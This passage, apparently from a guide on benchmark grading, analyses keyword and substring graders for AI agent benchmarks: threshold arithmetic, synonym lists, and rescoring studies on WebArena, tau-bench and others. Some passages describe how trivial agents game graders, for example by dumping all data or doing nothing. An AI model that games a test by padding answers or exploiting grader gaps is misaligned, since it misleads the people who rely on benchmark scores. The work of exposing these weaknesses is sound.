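*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) turned problems like these into a checklist for benchmark designers. UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* includes five tests for graders that match strings. The first two apply to any such grader and the other three to substring search. The examples here use the checkout failure.

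| The grader should handle | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Equivalent wording | It rejects "deployment" when the key says "release" |
| Redundant words | It rejects "It was the release" because the key says only "release" |
| Negation | It accepts answer C |
| Listing every possible answer | It accepts an answer that blames the release, the network, the disk and the traffic all at once |
| Guessing | The question is "Did the release cause it?" and the key is "yes" |

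Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Two of them, WebArena and tau-bench, use substring search. Both passed the first two tests and failed the other three.

#### What the WebArena figure measures

WebArena has agents carry out tasks on copies of shopping, forum, software-development and map sites. *WebChoreArena* (2025), which uses the same evaluation method, describes three ways of grading a text answer. With "exact_match", the answer must equal the reference. With "must_include", the reference may appear anywhere in the answer. With "fuzzy_match", a language model decides whether the answer and the reference mean the same thing. According to *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper on a computer-use agent, 176 WebArena tasks use "must_include" and 45 use "exact_match".

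In their results section, Zhu and colleagues report that two faults together make WebArena overstate agents' performance by 1.4–5.2%. Substring search ignores irrelevant material, so an agent can pass by listing everything on a page. The model judge also accepts an empty reply on tasks where the correct answer is "N/A". Their introduction gives the top of this range, 5.2%, and attributes it to problems in string matching, but the range covers both faults.

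In one worked example, a model judge passed a wrong answer. The agent had to give the total time for a walk from MIT to Harvard followed by a drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer was 63 minutes, but the agent gave 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, which add up to 53. A simple search for "63" would have failed this answer.

#### Doing nothing on tau-bench

Tau-bench tests customer-service agents for an airline and a retailer. An agent passes if the company's database ends up in the right state and, on some tasks, if the reply contains a required piece of text. Zhu and colleagues tried two trivial agents, one of which did nothing and passed 38% of the airline tasks. It passed tasks in which the agent should refuse a request, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the right outcome is an unchanged database. An agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%, and Zhu's slides for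 *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* give the same score for o3-mini-high.

The other trivial agent output all the data and passed 40% of the airline tasks, 2 points more than the agent that did nothing. Those 2 points came from text matching. On the retail tasks, outputting all the data scored 9.6% and doing nothing scored 6.0%, so text matching contributed 3.6 points. Most of the unearned passes on tau-bench came from tasks that reward inaction, not from text matching. Both trivial agents are easy to build, and a keyword benchmark should include them. For the checkout question, the agent that outputs all the data would paste in the logs.

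### Correct answers that fail to match

WebArena's grader also rejects some runs that succeeded. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) reviewed GPT-5.5 runs that the grader had marked as failed on a subset of 165 WebArena tasks. In each of four set-ups, they found 9 to 14 runs that had succeeded, which lowered the measured success rate by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Strict formatting and string matching caused some of these errors. In other cases, the grader missed a successful change to a page, or the agent finished the task but ended the run in a way that the grader didn't accept.

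Gan and colleagues re-examined only failures, so they couldn't have found false accepts. Their result is compatible with the overstatement that Zhu and colleagues report, since the same grader can pass padded answers and fail correct ones. Their result also fits AgentRewardBench's earlier finding that rule-based graders undercount successes on web tasks.

Other researchers have changed the grader. *Surfer 2* replaced string matching with a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges. WebArena Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark, has a new evaluator for text answers. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) still used the original graders for many tasks because some of the new ones didn't work with its agent.

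*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) examines how much wording alone can lower a model's score. It has 142 questions on Australian clinical rules, which each model answers once unaided and once with the relevant rule supplied. Epstein counts a wrong answer both times as a reasoning failure. Models fill in a form, and every field must match the answer key exactly, which is stricter than keyword coverage.

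Epstein read the apparent reasoning failures and found that many were correct answers written differently from the key. "The entire limb" failed against the key "entire_limb", and "only if clinically necessary" failed against "clinically necessary". The range "2–6" failed because the answer used an en dash and the key used a hyphen. Substring search would have fixed only the "clinically necessary" case.

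Epstein gave nine of these questions fixed lists of options and ran every model on them again. Reasoning failures on the nine fell from 107 to 16. Grading errors explain only part of the drop, because recognizing an answer in a list is also easier than producing it. The data can't separate the two effects.

A program that ignored case, underscores, types of dash and leading articles recovered 25 of the 107 failures on questions with known wording problems. Most of the others were paraphrases. For the free-text questions still in the benchmark, the same cleaning would recover only 20 of 458 wrong answers. The cleaning is still worth doing because it takes almost no effort.

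### What better code can fix

Code can handle case, dashes, underscores, plurals and number words, and a designer can check each rule with a handful of test answers. Code can also recognize stock refusals and remove any text the agent has copied from the question or source material. With synonym lists, it can recognize some paraphrases, but not all.

Some errors are ordinary bugs. Stinard found that the software had cut every saved answer to 500 characters before grading, so no keyword after that point could match. This lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 with retrieval by an estimated 1 to 3 points.

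Rules can also detect simple negation, at least in text with predictable phrasing. Stinard's retrieval system labels conditions in hospital notes by looking for 122 patterns, such as "no evidence of", "denies" and "ruled out", though the keyword grader doesn't use these labels. In a test on 189 mentions Stinard had labelled by hand, 98% of the conditions the rules marked as absent really were absent, and the rules found 96% of all the absent ones. Agents' reports are less formulaic than hospital notes, so the same approach would probably do worse on them.

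Hedging was much harder. Half of the conditions that the rules marked as "possible" were marked wrongly, mostly because a word like "likely" stood near a condition that the patient definitely had. In "edema, likely due to noncompliance", the swelling is certain and only its cause is in doubt, so a grader has to work out what "likely" applies to. Grading answer C correctly requires knowing that a healthy connection pool is not an exhausted one. Attribution and contradictions between sentences also require a person or model judge that can interpret the text.

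A program can flag any answer in which a keyword shares a sentence with a negative, a hedge or a word like "suspected", and leave the grading of those answers to a person. In the checkout example, this rule would flag C because of "no part" and let A pass.

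## The 50% threshold and its effect on scores

The threshold turns coverage into a pass or a fail. On the four-keyword checkout list, any two keywords are enough to pass, and three of the six possible pairs leave out "exhausted", the only claim keyword. Two answers can both pass without sharing a keyword, if one contains "connection pool" and "exhausted" and the other contains "release" and "timeout".

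The 50% threshold matters most when an answer lacks the half that would make it right. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a phone, splits each task into 4 to 13 criteria. The strongest agents met most of the criteria even on tasks they failed, so a 50% threshold would probably turn many of those failures into passes.

### A simple model of the pass rate

Suppose that an answer contains each of *k* keywords with the same probability *p*, and that the presence of one keyword doesn't affect the others. The number of hits then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of tosses of a biased coin. The chance of passing is

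P(pass) = Σ C(*k*, *h*) *p*^*h* (1 − *p*)^(*k* − *h*), summed from *h* = ⌈*k*/2⌉ to *k*.

Here ⌈*k*/2⌉ is half the number of keywords, rounded up, and C(*k*, *h*) is the number of ways to choose *h* keywords from *k*. The table uses illustrative values of *p* = 0.3 for wrong answers and *p* = 0.7 for correct ones.

| Keywords | Hits needed | Share needed in practice | Wrong answers that pass | Correct answers that pass |
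|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 51% | 91% |
| 3 | 2 | 67% | 22% | 78% |
| 4 | 2 | 50% | 35% | 92% |
| 5 | 3 | 60% | 16% | 84% |
| 6 | 3 | 50% | 26% | 93% |
| 10 | 5 | 50% | 15% | 95% |

With four keywords, for example, a wrong answer fails if it matches none (0.7⁴ = 0.24) or only one (4 × 0.3 × 0.7³ = 0.41), so it has a 35% chance of passing.

The pass rates rise and fall as lists get longer because the required number of matches is rounded up to a whole number. An answer needs two matches from a list of three keywords and still only two from a list of four, which gives it one more chance of a match. A list of five requires three. A nominal threshold of 50% is therefore 67% for a three-keyword list and 60% for a five-keyword list. The difference shrinks as lists grow, but most keyword lists are short.

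With an even number of keywords, an answer can also match exactly half of them. With four keywords, 26% of wrong answers and 26% of correct ones have exactly two hits. If the rule required *more than* half instead of *at least* half, only 8% of wrong answers would pass, but the pass rate for correct answers would also drop, to 65%. A benchmark should therefore specify whether exactly half is enough to pass.

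These differences affect the final score. An agent that answers 40% of questions correctly would score 58% if every question had four keywords and 43% if every question had five. A benchmark that mixes long and short keyword lists applies different standards under a single threshold.

The threshold also narrows the gap between agents' scores. With four keywords, an agent that is right 40% of the time would score 58%, and one that is right 60% of the time would score 69%, so a true gap of 20 points shrinks to 11. With ten keywords, they would score 47% and 63%, a gap of 16 points.

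### Why real keywords are not independent

An answer that contains "connection pool" is more likely to contain "exhausted" too, because both belong to the same explanation. In the extreme case, where all the keywords appear together or not at all, the pass rates are 30% for wrong answers and 70% for correct ones, the same as with a single keyword. Adding near-duplicates therefore makes a list look more thorough but doesn't make it more accurate.

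Keywords also differ in how often they appear. Suppose wrong answers to the checkout question contain each of the three topic keywords with probability 0.8 and "exhausted" with probability 0.1. Even if the four are independent, 91% of wrong answers contain at least two and pass. The topic keywords alone produce nearly all of these passes.

A less accurate agent can also score higher than a more accurate one if its wrong answers contain more of the keywords. For example, on a test with four keywords per question, agent X is right 40% of the time, and its wrong answers are wordy and contain each keyword with probability 0.5. Agent Y is right 50% of the time, and its wrong answers contain each keyword with probability 0.3. If correct answers from both agents contain each keyword with probability 0.7, X scores 78% and Y scores 63% at the 50% threshold.

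### Rescoring real runs

Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Messier*, measured how much the pass rule affects scores on real runs. They collected results from 30 agent benchmarks, three of which had separate results for several checks per task. They scored the same runs three ways: requiring every check, requiring at least half, and giving partial credit for the share of checks met.

| Benchmark | Checks per task | Every check required | At least half required | Mean share of checks met | Rank correlation, mean share and every check |
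|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarveyAI-Lab (legal work) | 23–194 | 0.17% | 30.28% | 29.27% | 0.975 |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 1.5 on average | 80.0% | 98.5% | 89.2% | 1.000 |
| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 3.1 on average | 15.1% | 35.2% | 34.0% | 0.986 |

On HarveyAI-Lab, the same work scores close to zero under one rule and nearly one-third under another. About 0.2% of runs met every check, and a further 8.2% met at least 80% of the checks but not all of them, so a threshold of 80% would pass about 8.4%. No run on τ²-bench fell into this second group, but that is less informative than it looks, because an agent can meet 80% of a task's checks without meeting them all only if the task has at least five.

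The HarveyAI-Lab result also shows that checks can be far from independent. The average task has 60 checks. If each check independently had a 29% chance of success, fewer than one run in a thousand would meet at least half of them on a task of that length, and fewer than 3% would even on the shortest tasks. In fact, 30% of runs did, because some runs met most of their checks and others met very few. The binomial model therefore can't predict a benchmark's pass rate from its average coverage, although it explains the effect of rounding well.

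These figures come from verifier checks, not keyword matches. On HarveyAI-Lab, a model graded whether the work met each check, which is harder to pass by accident than a word search. A keyword list could therefore pass more bad work at a 50% threshold than these figures suggest.

The agents ranked in nearly the same order whether scoring gave partial credit or required every check to pass. But Krsteski and colleagues caution that they had few agents per benchmark, and they report no rank correlation for the 50% rule. HarveyAI-Lab had only five agents, and its correlation of 0.975 between the two rankings is what a single tie would produce if they were otherwise identical.

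#### Moving a keyword threshold

*Model-Driven Requirements Configuration with Three-Valued Uncertainty Scoring* (Ibrahim, 2026) varies a keyword-based threshold for a system that reads a software project's description and selects matching requirements from a catalogue. Ibrahim had no expert answer key for most projects, so a choice between options counted as "mandated" if the requirement shared at least two content words with the description. Otherwise it counted as "indeterminate", meaning allowed but not clearly requested.

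Requiring one shared word made 18.0% of all decisions indeterminate, requiring two made 24.7% indeterminate, and requiring three made 31.0% indeterminate. This threshold is a number of words rather than a share of a list, but it works in the same way. The rule applies to only 415 of the 1,535 decisions, so its effect looks smaller as a percentage of all decisions. The other 1,120 get their label in other ways, for example because the requirement is compulsory or purely optional. Moving from one word to three changed about 200 of the 415, or nearly half.

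Ibrahim notes that the indeterminate decisions were mostly in the same kinds of choice at every setting. The overall pattern is therefore more reliable than the percentage. Ibrahim also warns that the descriptions and the catalogue share vocabulary, which could make too many choices look mandated.

#### When rankings hold and when they don't

The effect of moving a threshold depends on how many answers score between the old value and the new one. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) counts a model's extracted statement as correct if its word overlap with the reference is high enough. Raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.90 lowered the scores of two models by less than 6 points in every category and never changed which model was ahead.

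Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EverydayBench*, found much larger changes in scores but similar stability in rankings. Their agents do everyday tasks on the live web, such as planning trips and comparing products, and a model judge scores each part of the result. Across 19 agent set-ups, 53.9% of runs passed at a cut-off of 75%, 31.7% at 85% and 7.4% at 95%. The ranking at 75% had a rank correlation of 0.974 with the ranking at 85%, and 0.868 with the ranking at 95%, where few runs passed.

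Other rankings are less stable. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checks whether references written by language models exist by scoring how well each one matches a real publication. Lowering the required score from 80 to 65 moved GPT-5-nano from second place to fifth, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.758.

*Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) measures how often eight models include the same key points when they answer five times. The ranking barely changed when a point had to appear in two of the five answers instead of three (correlation 0.92). When it had to appear in four, the correlation with the original ranking was only 0.40. Designers can't tell whether a ranking will hold at a new threshold without rescoring the answers.

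### Is there a reason to choose 50%?

Published arguments for setting the threshold at 50% in particular are hard to find. Krsteski and colleagues use 50% as a comparison without defending it. Moskalewicz, Sterna and colleagues (2026) call their own 50% cut-off "arbitrary" in a psychiatric study, *Computational Phenomenology of Borderline Personality Disorder*. They asked three language models to identify themes in interviews with patients, then compared those themes with 12 that human researchers had found. Two experts counted a model's main theme as a match if it covered more than half of the original theme's meaning.

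The experts judged meaning rather than searching for words, but the 50% threshold was lenient here too. GPT-4o's published overlap score works out to three matching themes, but the model matched none on a separate measure that required every part of a human theme to appear somewhere in the model's themes. The two measures count themes differently, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference.

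#### Pass marks in human exams

In *Use of Multiple-Select Multiple-Choice Items in a Dental Undergraduate Curriculum*, Kanzow, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) explain that a 60% pass mark corresponds to knowing half the material once guessing is included. If each question has five options and one correct answer, a student who knows half the material gets 50% from knowledge and, on average, another 10% from guessing the rest.

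If an agent mentions 30% of the keywords without understanding the problem, an agent that understands a share *u* of the answer has an expected keyword coverage of *u* + 0.3(1 − *u*), which reaches 0.5 at *u* = 0.29. Under this assumption, an agent can meet the 50% threshold on average while understanding less than a third of the answer.

As with agents, the choice of scoring rule can greatly change exam scores. Kanzow and colleagues also rescored real exam answers under dozens of published rules. On 828 answers to true-or-false items with several statements each, the mean score was 0.86 under a rule that gave equal credit for every correct statement and 0.02 under one that heavily penalized guessing.

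#### When half is the best cut-off

The simple model can justify 50% under narrow conditions. Let a correct answer contain each keyword with probability *p* and a wrong answer with probability *q*. Each hit multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by *p*/*q*, and each miss multiplies them by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*). If correct and wrong answers are equally common, hits and misses cancel out when coverage equals

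*c* = ln[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)] / ln[*p*(1 − *q*) / (*q*(1 − *p*))],

where ln is the natural logarithm. Above *c*, the answer is more likely correct than wrong. With *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.3, *c* is exactly 0.5. If a good synonym list raises *p* to 0.9 and leaves *q* alone, *c* rises to 0.64. If *p* is 0.7 but wrong answers rarely contain the keywords (*q* = 0.1), *c* falls to 0.36. The formula also explains why topic keywords are useless on their own: when *p* equals *q*, a hit multiplies the odds by 1.

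The best cut-off also depends on how hard the benchmark is. On a hard benchmark, most answers are wrong, so even a small false-accept rate produces many errors. Suppose there are ten keywords, *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.3, and 80% of the answers are wrong. Requiring five hits misgrades 13% of the answers, while requiring six misgrades 7%.

#### Basing the threshold on experts' answers

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with 30 criteria per case, bases its threshold on answers written by physicians. Physicians answered 285 of the cases, and a separate group of physicians graded the answers. On average, the answers met 10.19 criteria, or 34%. About a quarter of the answers met more than 14, so a 50% threshold would have failed roughly three-quarters of them.

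Zheng and colleagues therefore set the threshold at 10. This is easier to defend than a round percentage, but an average is still an odd pass mark. The median physician answer met nine criteria, so at least half of the physicians' own answers fall below the threshold. Physicians may also leave out things they consider obvious, in which case low coverage would not reliably indicate a bad answer.

Under their scoring rule, an answer that meets *s* of the 30 criteria gets zero if *s* is below 10 and (*s* − 9)/21 otherwise. Meeting 10 criteria earns 4.8%, 15 earns 28.6% and 30 earns full marks. This keeps some of the information that a pass/fail score would discard, while giving no credit for a few scattered matches. GPT-5.2 met 52.1% of the criteria on average but scored 32.9%.

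### Alternatives to a plain threshold

#### Raw coverage

A benchmark can report the average share of keywords matched without applying a threshold, as LegalAgentBench does. This removes the jump between lists with odd and even numbers of keywords, and an answer earns credit for every additional keyword it matches. But half-complete answers also add to the score, so a user who needs finished work can't tell from GPT-4o's 0.79 on LegalAgentBench how many answers were complete.

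The two measures can rank agents differently. In *EverydayBench*, one set-up came seventeenth of 19 by average score but eighth by pass rate. Huang and colleagues say such differences arise because the pass rate rewards complete results more than partial ones.

Raw coverage also regularly gives points to wrong answers. In the simple model, agents that are right 40% and 60% of the time have average coverages of 46% and 54%. This 8-point gap is the same for any list length, while a threshold on ten keywords gives a 16-point gap.

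#### A higher bar or mandatory keywords

Raising the threshold to 75% or 100% reduces false accepts but rejects more correct answers that are brief or worded differently. Making a keyword mandatory, as with "exhausted" in the earlier checkout lists, adds a requirement without raising the threshold.

Which approach works better depends on the keywords. The table compares them for a four-keyword list in two invented situations. In the first, all keywords are equally informative, and each appears with probability 0.3 in wrong answers and 0.7 in correct ones. In the second, three topic keywords each appear with probability 0.8 in both wrong and correct answers, while a claim keyword appears with probability 0.1 in wrong answers and 0.7 in correct ones. The claim keyword is the mandatory one in the second situation.

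| Rule | Equal keywords: wrong pass | Equal keywords: correct pass | Topic and claim keywords: wrong pass | Topic and claim keywords: correct pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2 of 4 | 35% | 92% | 91% | 96% |
| At least 3 of 4 | 8% | 65% | 55% | 78% |
| All 4 | 1% | 24% | 5% | 36% |
| At least 2, one of them mandatory | 20% | 68% | 10% | 69% |

When the keywords are equally informative, raising the threshold works better than making one keyword mandatory. Requiring three of four keywords rejects far more wrong answers and only a few more correct ones. When most of the keywords are topic keywords, a higher threshold still passes more than half of the wrong answers, while requiring the claim keyword rejects nine in ten.

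The drawback is that 31% of correct answers fail, nearly all because they express the claim in other words. If synonyms raised the chance of detecting the claim from 0.7 to 0.9, about 89% of correct answers would pass. Each additional mandatory keyword lowers the pass rate. If two keywords are mandatory and each appears independently in 70% of correct answers, at most 49% of correct answers can pass.

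*EverydayBench* requires an average score of at least 85% and at least 3 out of 5 on every part. The per-part minimum has little effect at that threshold, since removing it would pass only five more of the 1,463 runs. A minimum matters more at a 50% threshold, where an answer can pass while lacking half of what it needs.

Zheng and colleagues found that easy criteria rarely replaced the important ones. In about half of their cases, an answer could have reached the threshold of 10 criteria by meeting only generic ones, such as clear communication and safety disclaimers. Only about 1% of the answers that reached the threshold met no criterion specific to the case. This suggests that easy criteria may rarely replace important ones when the criteria are detailed and a capable judge checks them. Keywords are easier to match by accident, as answer C did three times while blaming the wrong component.

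#### A threshold fitted to human labels

Designers can also choose the threshold that best reproduces human verdicts on a sample of answers. This is the most direct way to replace an arbitrary number, but it needs enough labelled answers and a separate sample to test the result. No threshold can fix a list that gives wrong answers more hits than correct ones, as the checkout list does with C, which is wrong, and B, which is correct.

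### Reporting several thresholds

Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Atlas*, treat the threshold as a choice about reporting, because anyone can apply a new one to stored coverage scores. Their benchmark has 1,000 tasks in which agents use real software tools, and each task has 4.7 factual claims on average. A model judge gives full, half or no credit for each claim. The main results use a threshold of 0.75, but an appendix gives average coverage and the pass rate at three thresholds. These are five of its 20 models:

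| Model | Mean coverage | Pass at 0.50 | Pass at 0.75 | Pass at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 0.862 | 89.6% | 82.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.839 | 90.6% | 78.2% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.821 | 90.2% | 75.3% | 56.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.780 | 84.1% | 69.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.517 | 55.8% | 40.2% | 27.1% |

The rankings at 0.50 and 0.75 have a correlation of 0.965 across all 20 models, which Bandi and colleagues cite in support of a single headline threshold. Despite this, GPT-5.5 falls from second at 0.50 to sixth at 0.75. A 50% threshold separates weak models from strong ones, but it gives the strong ones nearly the same score. The six best models at 0.75 are within about 2 points of one another at 0.50 and spread over 15 points at 0.90.

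For a keyword benchmark, the most useful thing to report is the number of answers with each number of hits. Suppose that an agent answers 200 questions, each with four keywords:

| Hits | Answers with exactly this many | Pass rate if this many are required |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 100% |
| 1 | 30 | 80% |
| 2 | 50 | 65% |
| 3 | 45 | 40% |
| 4 | 35 | 17.5% |

Average coverage is 51%, and the score at a 50% threshold is 65%. Of the 130 passing answers, 50 have exactly two keyword hits and would fail if the rule required one more. Those 50 and the 30 answers that failed by one hit are the ones to read first when checking the grader.

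The thresholds in such a table should correspond to different numbers of hits. With four keywords, thresholds of 30%, 40% and 50% all require two hits, so identical scores at all three are no evidence that the result is robust. If lists vary in length, the designer should give a separate table for each length or publish the number of hits for every question. Any mandatory keywords need their own column, since an answer can have three hits and still fail because it lacks a mandatory one. The designer should fix both the keyword list and the headline threshold before the scored run.

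## Synonym lists and their effect on scores

A synonym list can raise the score of answer B, the correct explanation of the checkout failure that scored 0/4. Suppose the expert keeps the original four keywords but also accepts "deployment" and "update" for *release*, "hung" and "no response" for *timeout*, and "database connections" for *connection pool*. B then scores 3/4 and passes.

A new wrong answer, E, does too: "An update to the payment provider left it with no response; database connections were normal." According to E, the fault was in another company's system and the database was not involved.

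| Answer | Original list | With synonyms | In truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the release leaked connections | 4/4 | 4/4 | correct |
| B: the same explanation in other words | 0/4 | 3/4 | correct |
| C: a network fault | 3/4 | 3/4 | wrong |
| D: a burst of traffic | 3/4 | 3/4 | wrong |
| E: the payment provider | 0/4 | 3/4 | wrong |

All five answers now pass, so the question no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. "Deployment" is a fair equivalent of *release*, but "update" can mean a change to any system. "Database connections" is related to *connection pool*, but an answer can mention connections without referring to the pool. "No response" describes a symptom that many faults can cause.

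These synonyms are also all for topic keywords, and the claim keyword, *exhausted*, has none. The expert would do better to start from the stricter list given earlier, which requires both *exhausted* and *leaked*. If "none were left" counts as a synonym for *exhausted* and "never gave back" as one for *leaked*, A and B pass while C, D and E fail. Adding the loose synonyms for *release* and *connection pool* would not change these results.

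### How synonyms change the pass rates

In the binomial model from the previous section, adding synonyms makes hits more likely in wrong answers as well as correct ones. On their own, the four keywords each have a hit probability of 0.3 in wrong answers and 0.7 in correct ones. Each keyword now also has two synonyms that appear independently of it and of each other. If each synonym appears in 10% of wrong answers, a wrong answer misses all three wordings with probability 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.567, so the chance of a hit rises from 0.3 to 0.433. If each synonym appears in 30% of correct answers, the chance of a hit in a correct answer rises from 0.7 to 1 − 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.853.

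| Synonyms per keyword | Hits required | Wrong answers that pass | Correct answers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 4 | 35% | 92% |
| 2 | 2 of 4 | 58% | 99% |
| 4 | 2 of 4 | 75% | over 99% |
| 2 | 3 of 4 | 22% | 89% |
| 4 | 3 of 4 | 38% | 97% |

At the 50% threshold, adding the first two synonyms allows another 7 of every 100 correct answers to pass, along with another 23 of every 100 wrong ones. The increase is larger for wrong answers, even though each synonym is three times as common in correct answers as in wrong ones, because most correct answers were already passing. Adding the next two synonyms allows about 1 more of every 100 correct answers to pass and about 17 more of every 100 wrong ones.

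Adding two synonyms per keyword would raise the score from 58% to 74% for an agent that is right 40% of the time, and from 69% to 83% for one that is right 60% of the time. The gap between their scores would shrink.

If three hits are required instead of two, with two synonyms per keyword, only 22% of wrong answers pass, fewer than with no synonyms, while 89% of correct answers still pass. The formula for the best cut-off gives 0.67 for these values. Adding synonyms without reconsidering the threshold in effect lowers the pass mark.

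Real wordings are not independent, since a writer who says "deployment" has less need to say "release". If each wrong answer used at most one wording of each keyword, the chance of a hit would be 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.5, and 69% of wrong answers would pass at two hits.

### Sources of synonyms and their typical errors

Designers can write synonyms themselves, take them from a dictionary or specialist vocabulary, ask a language model for them, or collect them from answers in a pilot run. These sources tend to produce different kinds of errors.

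| Source | Main strength | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Knows what the question is about | Omits wordings the expert wouldn't use; adds related things, such as "database connections" |
| WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning | Covers everyday vocabulary | Wrong sense of a word |
| Medical vocabularies, such as SNOMED CT | Cover official names and abbreviations | Miss informal wording; may offer a broader or narrower concept |
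| Language model | Quickly suggests whole phrases | Offers related things, or a general class in place of one member |
| Pilot answers | Contain wordings that systems really use | Favour the systems in the pilot; include vague phrases that happened to occur in a correct answer |

WordNet's errors come from words with several meanings. *ChiKhaPo* (2025), a multilingual vocabulary test for language models, accepts a word as a synonym if it belongs to any WordNet group that contains the correct answer. Applied to the checkout list, this rule would accept "firing" for *release*, because both can mean dismissing an employee. An incident report containing "the alerts kept firing" would then match *release*.

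*'Just because you are right, doesn't mean I am wrong'* (Luo, Sampat and colleagues, 2021) compared several automatic sources of synonyms on GQA, a set of questions about images with one accepted answer each. The sources were WordNet, a database of everyday concepts called ConceptNet, and two tools that represent words as lists of numbers, BERT and counter-fitted word vectors. The measured accuracy of LXMERT, a model that answers such questions, rose from 60.06% to 61.79% with WordNet, 62.69% with BERT, 62.75% with the word vectors and 63.58% with ConceptNet.

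BERT's suggestions for "woman" included "man". Tools that learn words from context often make this mistake, because opposites appear in similar sentences. To remove such errors, Luo and colleagues took 50 sentences containing the original word, replaced it with the suggestion, and had another model estimate whether the new sentence followed from the old one. They dropped suggestions that scored below 0.5 on average and kept the six highest-scoring ones. The filtered combination of all sources gave an accuracy of 64.55%.

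Three annotators then reviewed the filtered lists and removed any entry that most of them thought could not replace the original answer. The filtered lists overlapped with the approved lists by 80.5%, compared with 48% for WordNet and 56% for BERT alone. This comparison favours the filtered lists, because the annotators started from them and could only delete entries. The 80.5% overlap still suggests that about a fifth of the entries were bad even after filtering.

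The filter also lets broader terms through. If a woman is wearing a dress, then a person is wearing a dress, so "people" stayed on the list for "women". Luo and colleagues accept such terms on purpose, which is reasonable when any sensible description of an image is acceptable. In the checkout question, however, the filter would allow "software change" to count as a match for *release*.

Adding an accurate synonym can raise the score of a wrong answer. *Counting Clues* (Jia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that picks a diagnosis by counting how often each candidate appears near the patient's symptoms in a huge collection of text. In one example, adding synonyms for "throbbing headache" moved the correct diagnosis from fourth place to first. In another, adding synonyms for "hypertension", such as "high blood pressure", raised the counts only for wrong diagnoses. A third symptom,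 "burnt rubber smell", had no standard medical synonym. These are hand-picked examples from a ranking task, so they don't show how often each outcome occurs, but anyone designing keyword lists should expect all three.

### HIVMedQA and its expanded F1 score

Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2025), in *HIVMedQA*, measured what synonyms do to a word-matching score on open questions about HIV care. Their program extracts the medical terms from the reference answer and from the model's answer. It then expands every term on both sides into a set containing the term and its synonyms. Two terms match if their sets have at least one member in common, and each term in the model's answer can match only once. With *T* for the reference terms and *E* for the terms in the answer,

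precision = matches / |*E*|, recall = matches / |*T*|, F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Recall is the counterpart of keyword coverage. Precision falls when an answer contains extra terms, so F1 penalizes additions that coverage ignores.

Adding synonyms to both the expert's terms and the agent's terms can match words that don't mean the same thing. For example, if *release* and *patch* each have "update" as a synonym, they match even though neither is on the other's list. Expanding only the expert's terms avoids this problem.

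The synonyms came from SNOMED CT, WordNet and a dictionary that GPT-4o wrote for terms in the reference answers. The researchers prompted GPT-4o to give at most five synonyms per term and to avoid broader drug classes. They submitted terms ten at a time because larger batches produced worse synonyms.

To choose among these sources, Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the reference answers without changing their meaning, then scored the rewordings. Some variants of the score also used lemmatization, which reduces words to their dictionary form.

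| Matching method | Average F1 on reworded reference answers |
|---|---|
| Plain | 0.47 |
| SNOMED CT | 0.49 |
| WordNet | 0.50 |
| WordNet with lemmatization | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o dictionary | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o dictionary with lemmatization | 0.53 |

Even the best version gave a faithful paraphrase only about half marks. The test can't show whether the synonyms caused false accepts, because it contains no wrong answers. A dictionary that treated all drugs as synonyms would look like an improvement on this test. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage over the other sources, since it wrote both the dictionary and the paraphrases.

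The researchers used the last method in the table to score ten models, and had GPT-4o grade the same answers as a model judge. These are five of the models, with the judge's marks for knowledge recall:

| Answers | Expanded F1 | Model judge, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Meditron 3-70B | 0.23 | 3.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.22 | 4.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.17 | 4.43 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.15 | 2.13 |
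| Med42-70B | 0.14 | 3.90 |
| Reworded reference answers | 0.53 | 4.93 |

Across all ten models, the two sets of scores have a rank correlation of about 0.39. Llama 3.2-1B, included as an example of poor performance, scored higher on F1 than the much larger Med42-70B, although Med42-70B left several questions unanswered.

Missing synonyms explain only part of the disagreement. In one case, Gemini gave the correct diagnosis, progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, in the same words as the reference. The answer scored 0.20 because it also explained the symptoms, but a plain keyword search would have given it full credit. In another, the reference was "Cryptosporidium parvum" and Gemini named only the genus, *Cryptosporidium*, in a long answer that scored 0.15. A keyword grader would pass that answer only if the expert had listed the genus.

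Both examples favour the model judge, but no clinicians checked its marks. Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues say that such a check is still needed.

### Deciding what counts as a synonym

A written rule makes a synonym list easier to apply consistently. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether AI tools notice that an article has been withdrawn. The researchers had ChatGPT 4 write keywords for articles that lacked them, and they needed a written rule to check how closely those keywords matched the ones from Claude, Gemini and Perplexity.

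| Relationship | Example | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling or hyphenation | "meta-analysis" and "meta analysis" | yes |
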